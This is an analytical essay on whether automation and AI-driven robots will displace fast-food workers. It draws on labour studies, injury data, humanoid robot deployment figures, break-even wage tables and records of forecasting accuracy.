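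Owners also stop hiring when sales fall, so a drop in hires is weak evidence of automation without the chains' records of when each restaurant got its machines. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which both sides used in the debate over California's wage law, break down hires by age, sex and race. Researchers could use them to check whether restaurants are hiring fewer teenagers, but the data don't cover equipment.

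The clearest evidence of this pattern comes from German factories, where *Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, found that robots didn't make manufacturing workers more likely to lose their jobs. Many moved to different work at the same plant, and factory employment fell because plants hired fewer young people. This may be partly because German law makes dismissals expensive. American fast-food owners can dismiss workers easily but usually don't need to.

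The slow decline of an occupation seems easier on workers than sudden closure. Edin, Evans and colleagues found that people in shrinking occupations lost less than people who went through mass layoffs. The decline took years or decades, so some workers retired, others moved to different occupations, and fewer people entered.

The missing vacancies hurt jobseekers less if other employers are hiring. Operating a telephone switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women until AT&T mechanised over half of the US network between 1920 and 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that switched at different times. Young women who came of age after the switch were just as likely to have jobs as those who came of age before it, because clerical and service work had grown.

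### Where restaurant workers went after 2020

Automation was not why most people left restaurants during the labour shortage. In *What Happened to North Carolina's Restaurant Workers After the COVID-19 Recession?*, Berger-Gross (2022) traced the state's restaurant workers through linked state employment records. North Carolina had 504,000 of them in 2021, about 39,000 fewer than if earlier growth had continued. An increase in people leaving for other industries accounted for 47 percent of the shortfall, and an increase in people leaving the workforce accounted for 32 percent. Most of the rest came from fewer people moving into restaurants from other industries.

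Estimates of the share who stopped working may be too high. State records usually cover only employees within the state, so a cook who moved to another state or started delivering for an app would probably count as having left the workforce.

The new jobs were mostly in better-paying industries, though sometimes the difference was small. A typical restaurant job in North Carolina paid $22,000 in 2021, compared with $24,000 in food shops and $31,000 in administrative and support services, which include temp agencies, cleaning and security. Typical pay in professional services was nearly three times the restaurant figure. But these are averages for whole industries, and a former cook who joins an accounting firm may work in a lower-paid role, such as receptionist.

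National figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Top Job Flow Origins/Destinations for NAICS Subsectors* (2024) show where restaurant and bar workers went when they moved straight to another employer:

| Next employer | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another restaurant or bar | 44.9 percent | 43.6 percent | 43.6 percent |
| Administrative and support services | 8.4 percent | 6.9 percent | 6.8 percent |
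| General merchandise stores | 3.6 percent | 4.9 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Food and drink shops | 3.1 percent | 3.5 percent | 3.4 percent |
| Hotels | 2.5 percent | 2.2 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Professional and technical services | 2.1 percent | 2.1 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Outpatient health care | 1.7 percent | 1.9 percent | 2.0 percent |
| All others | 33.7 percent | 34.8 percent | 35.5 percent |

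More than two in five workers who left went to another restaurant or bar. The rest mostly went to the same industries that leavers had gone to before the pandemic, though for a while more of them went to big stores. In North Carolina, more people left, but the main destinations also stayed the same.

*Restaurants can’t find workers because they’ve found better jobs* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) reported that many people laid off early in the pandemic had moved to office work. That doesn't fit very well with the Census Bureau's table, where the share of workers going straight into professional services hardly changed. But the table leaves out anyone who spent months without work between jobs, as many people laid off in the spring of 2020 did. It also groups office jobs in finance and information under "all others".

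### What happens to people whose jobs a machine takes

No published study appears to have followed fast-food workers after a machine took over their jobs. The best evidence on individual workers comes from private firms in the Netherlands outside finance. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) tracked people who already worked at a firm when it spent unusually heavily on automation. These workers became more likely to leave, and over five years they lost a total of 9 percent of one year's earnings because they worked fewer days.

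For someone earning $18,700 a year, that loss would be about $1,700 over five years. The average includes people who kept their jobs, so those who left probably lost much more. American fast-food workers may also have less support, because some earn too little or leave too soon to qualify for unemployment benefits.

Losses were larger at small firms and among older and middle-educated workers. Similarly, switchboard operators did worse than the young women who came after them. Ten years after their city mechanised, the operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. A teenager who loses a counter job can probably find a similar one, but a 55-year-old who has worked at the same counter for a decade may have more trouble.

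Some technology seems to do workers no harm. Bessen and colleagues found no such losses when firms invested in computers, though a kiosk shares features with both computers and automation. *How Do Workers Adjust When Firms Adopt New Technologies?* (2021) found steadier employment and higher earnings at firms that adopted some newer digital tools. Service firms accounted for most of the benefit, but the technologies included AI and 3D printing, which are rather different from ordering kiosks.

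There is much less evidence on differences by sex, ethnicity and migration status. Most American cashiers are women, so self-checkout probably affects women more, while delivery robots would mostly take work from men. Immigrants do a large share of kitchen work, and those without permission to work can't claim unemployment benefits, so the same job loss could cost them more. These are inferences from who holds the jobs, which is a poor guide to how quickly any group finds new ones.

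### Pay and hours for those who stay

Employers usually say that machines free workers for other tasks. Salon (2024) reports that McDonald's franchisees installing kiosks that accept cash were moving cashiers to jobs such as "guest experience lead", where they help customers use the screens. Whether the new jobs are better depends partly on how many hours they offer.

The most direct evidence comes from South Korea. Yoon (2023), in *Technology adoption and jobs*, used surveys of about 3,000 restaurants a year from 2018 to 2021. Restaurants with kiosks had no clear reduction in paid staff, but they had fewer unpaid family workers, and their part-time workers earned about 15 percent less a month than those at similar restaurants without kiosks. Franchises accounted for most of these differences.

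The finding on staff numbers is uncertain. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 1.6 full-time workers per restaurant to a gain of about 3.5, and the average restaurant had only 1.5 to begin with. The surveys also covered different restaurants each year, so they don't show what a given restaurant paid before it bought a kiosk.

Yoon argues that pay is lower because kiosks raise the value of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. Another possibility is that part-timers work fewer days each month. In Yoon's comparison, part-timers at kiosk restaurants earned about 22 percent less a month and worked about 18 percent fewer days than those at closely matched restaurants. The difference in days isn't statistically significant, with only 222 restaurants in the comparison, but if it is real, it explains most of the lost pay. If the example restaurant cut everyone's week by two and a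 half hours, each worker would lose $37.50 a week at $15 an hour, a tenth of their pay, with no change in the hourly wage.

Kiosks could also change schedules. If a restaurant with kiosks can run the quiet afternoon with one fewer person, some workers may get a short lunch shift and a short dinner shift instead of one long shift. There seems to be no good evidence on how often this happens.

### Customers, queues and pace

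Self-checkout in shops gives some idea of how the work changes. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024) reports surveys of more than 14,000 workers at 135 large American retail and food companies. Where customers used self-checkout, 29 percent of workers said there were always too few staff to get everything done, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. The comparison adjusts for pay, age, schedules and several other differences.

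In workplaces that were always understaffed, 25 percent of workers said customers often or always bullied them, compared with 11 percent in other workplaces. Workers with self-checkout were 12 percent more likely to report this bullying, and understaffing accounts for an estimated half, roughly, of that difference. Six more workers in every hundred were understaffed where there was self-checkout, and understaffing raises the share bullied by 14 points, which adds less than one bullied worker per hundred. Frustration with the machines may explain some of the rest.

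But a store might install self-checkout because it can't hire enough people, and the survey can't show whether the understaffing or the machine came first. Only 18 percent of the food-service workers had self-checkout or an ordering app at work, so the results mostly describe shops.

*Pseudo-Automation* (2024), based on interviews with 22 current and former cashiers, describes self-checkout as moving work from employees to customers and giving employees the extra work of managing those customers. A cashier used to deal with one person at a time, but an attendant at six machines may have to check one customer's age while another argues about a price. In Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout*, a cashier said, "I'm the most costly thing there," and saw the machines as a way to cut costs.

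Mobile orders can also raise the pace of work, because people who order before they arrive don't see the long queue that might have put them off. When Starbucks workers went on strike during a cup giveaway in November 2023, their union wanted stores to turn off mobile ordering on busy promotion days. Order-takers who bag app orders all shift may have fewer unpleasant conversations but no chance to slow down.

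### Fewer serious injuries, more minor ones

The strongest claim for machines is that they remove dangerous work, and some evidence supports it. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes research by Brad Greenwood and two colleagues, who studied injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with 40 percent fewer severe injuries (those that kept someone off work) but 77 percent more of the less severe ones. This is probably because robots take over some hazardous tasks and leave people repeating a smaller range of movements at a faster pace.

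Amazon says that its robotic sites had lower injury rates than its other sites in 2022, including for injuries that caused workers to miss work. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found the opposite for 2019. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites the coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites, 54 percent more than at non-robotic ones.

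The figures cover different years and define serious injuries differently. The union coalition counts an injury as serious if the worker needs lighter duties, even without a day off, whereas Greenwood's team would class it as less severe. Comparisons between sites are also unreliable, because sites with robots tend to be larger and handle different goods. The Greenwood team's figures seem the best guide, and they support part of each side's claims.

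A fry robot might be safer for workers than a warehouse robot, because it keeps hands away from hot oil and a small kitchen is unlikely to organise everybody's work around its speed. Kiosks don't protect workers from burns, heavy boxes or wet floors. An order-taker who moves to the kitchen after a restaurant installs kiosks may face more of these hazards.

### Could weak office hiring push people into physical work?

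AI could hold down fast-food pay even if restaurants don't automate. If it reduces office hiring, more people may look for physical work, and employers could then fill shifts without raising pay.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if growth had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. The main cause is that people are not being hired, as with the restaurant's vacancies. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021.

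The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend used to calculate it. Levanon's earlier estimate in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, which extended the growth of 2015 to 2019, was twice as large. Besides AI, the report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month, so AI can hardly have started the decline.

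There seems to be no direct evidence that these missing office workers are taking jobs in restaurants or on delivery apps. The Census Bureau's table ends in 2022, too early to show whether they are. In 2019, professional services supplied less than 1.5 percent of the people restaurants hired directly from other employers, so a shift of office workers into restaurants would be fairly new.

The effect might instead come from people who don't leave. A graduate who worked at a burger restaurant through college and can't find an office job may stay there, and wouldn't be counted as a new arrival. Restaurant quits have fallen since 2021, which fits this explanation, but a general slowdown in hiring would explain the fall equally well.

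Even if many graduates looked for fast-food work, restaurant pay might change little. A tenth of the 1.5 million would equal about 4 percent of the people now working at fast-food counters, and minimum wages would limit how far pay could fall. Teenagers might have more trouble getting hired because they would be competing with graduates. Couriers have less protection in most places because anyone can log in to a delivery app. If 10 percent more couriers share the same orders at the same rates, each earns about 9 percent less an hour.

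Others expect physical workers to become scarcer. Levanon (2026), who thinks AI has begun to eliminate office jobs, also describes a shortage of blue-collar labour, citing the major impact of immigration policy and a working-age population that is no longer growing. KRDO's *As college graduates fret over finding jobs, a record shortage of workers* (2026) reports a similar projection. If they are right, a few hundred thousand former office workers would only partly fill the gap.

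Guastella (2026), in *What’s the truth about the blue-collar job ‘boom’?*, is sceptical of a Burning Glass analysis suggesting that workers without degrees may have their best job market in years. Part of the analysis's evidence is that the gap in unemployment between these workers and graduates has narrowed, but that can happen just because graduates are doing worse.

A shortage of electricians also wouldn't help fast-food workers much, because they can't take those jobs without training. Restaurant Dive says restaurant workers are losing some of their power to demand higher wages, but the fall in restaurant vacancies could explain that even if no office workers were moving into restaurant jobs. The household survey records education and occupation, so it could give an early sign of such a move. The share of graduates would rise faster among young fast-food workers than among young people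 in general.

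## Would cheaper and more capable robots change the answer?

A robot that could fry, assemble burgers and clean for less than about $50,000 a year would probably pay for itself in many fast-food restaurants. No robot on sale in late 2026 appears able to do all of that. But engineers no longer have to program every movement by hand, which used to be one of the main obstacles.

### Teaching a robot a task

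An ordinary industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed, so each part has to arrive in the same place. Newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Physical Intelligence*, 2026). Developers first train the model on large amounts of video and recorded robot movements. Dyna Robotics (2026) used more than a million hours of video filmed from a person's point of view.

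They then adapt the model to a particular job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the usual steps. Developers collect demonstrations of the task, train the model on them, test it on the robot, and use its failures to decide what to demonstrate next. One of the company's customers spent four days on this before its robot could smooth the edges of a small part.

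Robots can also improve with practice. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a method that learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and experts' corrections. Its developers tested it on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, the robot's output more than doubled and its failure rate fell by about half.

Varied food is less of a problem for a robot that learns from demonstrations, because its model can learn from many differently shaped buns. A new menu item might need new demonstrations instead of a new machine, whereas changing the menu at the automated drive-in of the 1960s was nearly impossible. Cramped kitchens are also easier to work in if the robot can stand where a cook stood and use the same counter.

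Even with better models, a robot would still need grease cleaned from its joints and worn grippers replaced, and it could still carry raw chicken juice to the lettuce. Keeping people safe may be harder in a kitchen than in a warehouse, where the owner can fence off an area. Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot about as tall as a man, and plans safety systems for its next version that would let it work beside people without barriers, according to GeekWire. The new version should also lift 50 pounds, up from 35, and fast-food crews sometimes have to lift that much. Many of these robots depend on a model that runs in a distant data centre. Some of Physical Intelligence's early customers had trouble with their network connections, and similar trouble could disrupt a restaurant's lunch service.

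### Robot arms in food factories

Robots that learn have gone furthest in factories that make ready meals. Chef Robotics rents out robot arms that place food in trays moving along a conveyor. By July 2026 the arms had made more than 120 million "servings" at nearly 20 plants, according to the company's *The Data Flywheel* (2026). A spokesperson told techandbusinessorg.vercel.app that a serving is one portion placed in a tray, not a whole meal.

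The total had reached 100 million in mid-April, according to Chef Robotics' *100 Million Servings and Counting* (2026). The robots were therefore placing about 200,000 portions a day, or 10,000 per plant. They were doing real work for paying customers, but still only a small amount. A worker placing ten portions a minute would need about 17 hours to match their daily output at an average plant.

Customers report large gains. PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* (2026) says that Café Spice doubled or tripled the output of each line and Amy's Kitchen raised labour productivity by 17 percent. The second figure is more useful here because it means the same output takes about 15 percent fewer hours of work.

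Assembling a burger is harder. Each robot on a conveyor line handles one ingredient, but one worker at a restaurant's prep table makes the whole meal, according to 01net.it's *Chef Robotics Advances Bi-Manual Physical AI System for Prep Table Food Assembly*. Chef Robotics is developing a two-armed robot for this work. In a recent test, the robot's success rate at assembling burgers rose from 75 to 91.3 percent after the company added 4.5 percent more training data.

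You can turn a success rate into a time between failures:

average time between failures = 1 ÷ (attempts per hour × share that fail)

At 40 burgers an hour, a robot that succeeds 91.3 percent of the time fails about every 17 minutes. At 99 percent, the level Chef calls useful, it fails every two and a half hours. It would need a success rate of about 99.7 percent to average eight hours, a full shift, between failures. Some failures only waste a bun, but others need a worker's help.

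### Humanoids at work and on order

Most announcements about humanoid robots concern trials or future orders. This is how far some of the main projects have got:

| Robot | At work | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, at the logistics company GXO | 3 at one warehouse | two more sites from early 2027 |
| Digit, at the parts maker Schaeffler | 3, or 8 by Agility's count | – |
| Digit v5 | about 10 built | 1,000 for one customer, if Agility meets certain conditions |
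| Apollo, made by Apptronik | trials | up to 1,000 at GXO over four years, if trials succeed |
| R-noid, made by Robot.com | nearly 40 at about a dozen customers (June 2026) | – |

The Digit figures come from Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), which calls GXO's warehouse in Georgia the only deployment that a customer has confirmed. That seems too strict, since the ledger also reports Schaeffler's statement that three Digits work in its American plants. The customer for the 1,000 robots has financial ties to Agility. GXO's agreement with Apptronik is a letter of intent, and Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) says it depends on the trials.

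R-noid is the closest to restaurant work. It's a wheeled humanoid that runs a Physical Intelligence model, and its maker designed it to pack orders and load boxes (Popa, 2026, *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*). One R-noid packs food orders at a golf course in New York and loads them into delivery robots (智东西, 2026, *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人*).

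Agility's revenue gives another clue to how much paid work Digit does. The company took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots. At its planned rent of $8,500 a month, that would pay for between three and four robots for those six months. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* estimates that about 75 are installed, so most must be trials, cheaper rentals or robots that customers bought earlier.

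Digit's speed is also unclear, because nobody publishes how many totes (plastic storage boxes) each robot moves an hour or how often it needs help. The robots at GXO have moved more than 100,000 totes since June 2024. If that count was up to date in October 2026, they moved about 170 per working day, which would take a person about an hour at one tote every 20 seconds. The real total is probably higher, because the companies have repeated the figure without updating it. Agility reports about 98 percent accuracy while Digit is working. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, says the company hasn't yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years.

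A robot built for a single job can already work on a much larger scale. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots unload about 800,000 boxes a week from lorries and containers, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). The fleet unloads more boxes in a day than the 100,000 totes reported at GXO, though it has many more robots.

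Chinese trials have produced better speed figures. In one eight-hour trial that Nexithon describes, a robot called G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the time for a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. But a seat-belt part is the same shape every time. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper on a robot model, proposes a test that would suit kitchens better. The robot repeats a task, typically for an hour, and the test measures how much it completes and how long it runs without human help.

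### At what wage would a general-purpose robot pay?

Humanoid robots retail for about $19,000 to more than $100,000, according to PYMNTS's *Robot Makers Find Their Next Payday in Their Own Software* (2026). The price of a robot doesn't include installation, software and repairs, which can cost more than a cheap robot.

Agility plans to rent out its Digit v5 robot for $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 setup fee, or sell it for $200,000 plus $20,000 for setup and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Over five years, that averages $107,000 a year to rent or $80,000 a year to buy.

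Prices could fall a long way. Each robot costs about $150,000 to build, and Agility hopes to cut that to $30,000 if it makes 10,000 a year, according to *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026). To break even after delivery and servicing, Agility would need to charge about $48,000 a year per robot at today's build cost and $24,000 at the target.

The table applies the break-even rule to these four costs. For each hour of work the robot removes, the example restaurant saves the wage, 10 percent in payroll charges and $1.85 in recruiting and training. The restaurant is open every day of the year.

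| Yearly cost of the robot | Break-even wage at 4 paid hours removed a day | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $107,000 (Digit v5, rented) | $65 | $32 | $15 |
| $80,000 (Digit v5, bought) | $48 | $23 | $11 |
| $48,000 (today's build cost, no profit) | $28 | $13 | $6 |
| $24,000 (target build cost, no profit) | $13 | $6 | $2 |

At a $15 wage, even the rented robot would break even if it replaced a worker for 16 hours a day. Sankar reaches a similar conclusion for warehouses, where Digit costs about $49 an hour on one shift and matches the cost of a worker at about two shifts.

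A slow robot has to work longer to save the same amount. At half a person's speed, a robot working 16 hours replaces at most eight paid hours. That raises the break-even wage for a rented Digit from $15 to $32.

#### How several small savings add up to a shift

A robot that only fries often saves no wages on a quiet afternoon, but one that can do several tasks might. Suppose two people are working. In an hour, the kitchen worker spends 10 minutes frying, 20 assembling burgers, 20 cleaning and 10 restocking, while the counter worker has 20 minutes to spare. A frying robot would leave 50 minutes of kitchen work, too much for the counter worker to take on. If the robot could also assemble burgers and restock, only the 20 minutes of cleaning would remain, and the counter worker might be able to do it.

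| What the robot can do | Kitchen work left for people | Paid time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fry | 50 minutes | none |
| Fry and assemble | 30 minutes | none |
| Fry, assemble and clean | 10 minutes | 1 hour |

Automating the first two tasks spares the cook half an hour of work but saves the owner no money. Once the robot can also clean, the counter worker can do the restocking, and the owner needs only one person during quiet hours. Over eight such hours a day, that saves about $54,000 a year at a $15 wage. At busy times, the same robot could replace one person at the fryer or the prep table, which might bring the total to 16 hours of labor saved a day.

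The remaining worker would be alone, though, and would have to leave the counter whenever the robot got stuck. If that happened often, the owner could easily decide to bring the cook back.

A second or third robot would be harder to justify. If the restaurant needs three extra people only for two hours at lunch and two at dinner, a robot replacing one of them saves just four paid hours a day. Even at $48,000 a year, that robot wouldn't break even until the wage reached $28 an hour. An owner might therefore buy one robot and keep hiring people for the rush.

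One robot that replaced 16 hours of work a day would still remove 112 of the example restaurant's 500 weekly hours, the equivalent of four or five jobs.

### Forecasts of robots and what they count

Most recent forecasts are for the number of robots, and none of those covered here includes an estimate of how many restaurant jobs will disappear. In a September 2026 filing, Agility gave an illustrative plan for about 800 Digit v5 robots in operation in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. If all 25,000 went to fast-food restaurants and each replaced 16 hours of human work a day, they would do the work of about 112,000 people working 25 hours a week, or 3 percent of the country's fast-food and counter workers.

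Chinese forecasts are much higher. The government wants to be able to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026. Helen Fang of the bank HSBC expects China to ship about three times as many humanoids in 2026 as in 2025. In July, executives at the Chinese robot maker Agibot predicted "large-scale commercial application" of AI-controlled robots within the year, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

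Agibot was right about the scale, at least. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by HumanoidMegaHub. But theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 were actually working. Shipments are therefore a poor measure of how much work robots have taken over.

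### Which forecasting record is the better guide?

Forecasters have usually predicted automated restaurants too early, but most recent forecasts of AI progress have been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic.

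Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was around 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

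Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, however, found that median forecasts for several 2025 benchmarks were close to the results. The typical forecaster expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath at the end of that year, and the actual score was 40.7 percent.

Todd's record matters for restaurants because poor software helped hold kitchen robots back. If robot models improve as fast as other AI has, a burger robot could go from 91 percent to well above 99 percent within a few years. Developers can also copy a skill learned in one kitchen to every robot of the same type. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon already runs one large AI model on 500 robots.

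One reason to expect slower change is that somebody still has to build, install and repair the machines. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that hardware spreads more slowly than software. He saw a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, but Waymo's licence still covers only about 4,000 vehicles. Brooks has scored his predictions about robots and driverless cars every year since 2018. Many readers thought them too pessimistic, but in the eighth update he found them slightly too optimistic overall.

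Todd's own results suggest that AI's abilities have exceeded forecasts by more than its use at work has. Most forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4 percent of tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. They correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on employment. I would give more weight to the AI record when predicting what robots will be able to do by 2030, but I would trust the restaurant record more on how many kitchens will have them.

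This estimate could prove too low for the robots if GXO reports a profit on its humanoids by 2028, or if Agility has 800 new Digits at work in 2027 and renews most of its three-year contracts when they end. The strongest evidence would be a restaurant chain that tested general-purpose robots for a year, ordered more at full price, and scheduled fewer paid hours in the restaurants that used them than in similar ones that didn't. If customers return their robots after the first contract, or if most humanoids still go to theme parks in 2029, the slower record will look like the better guide.
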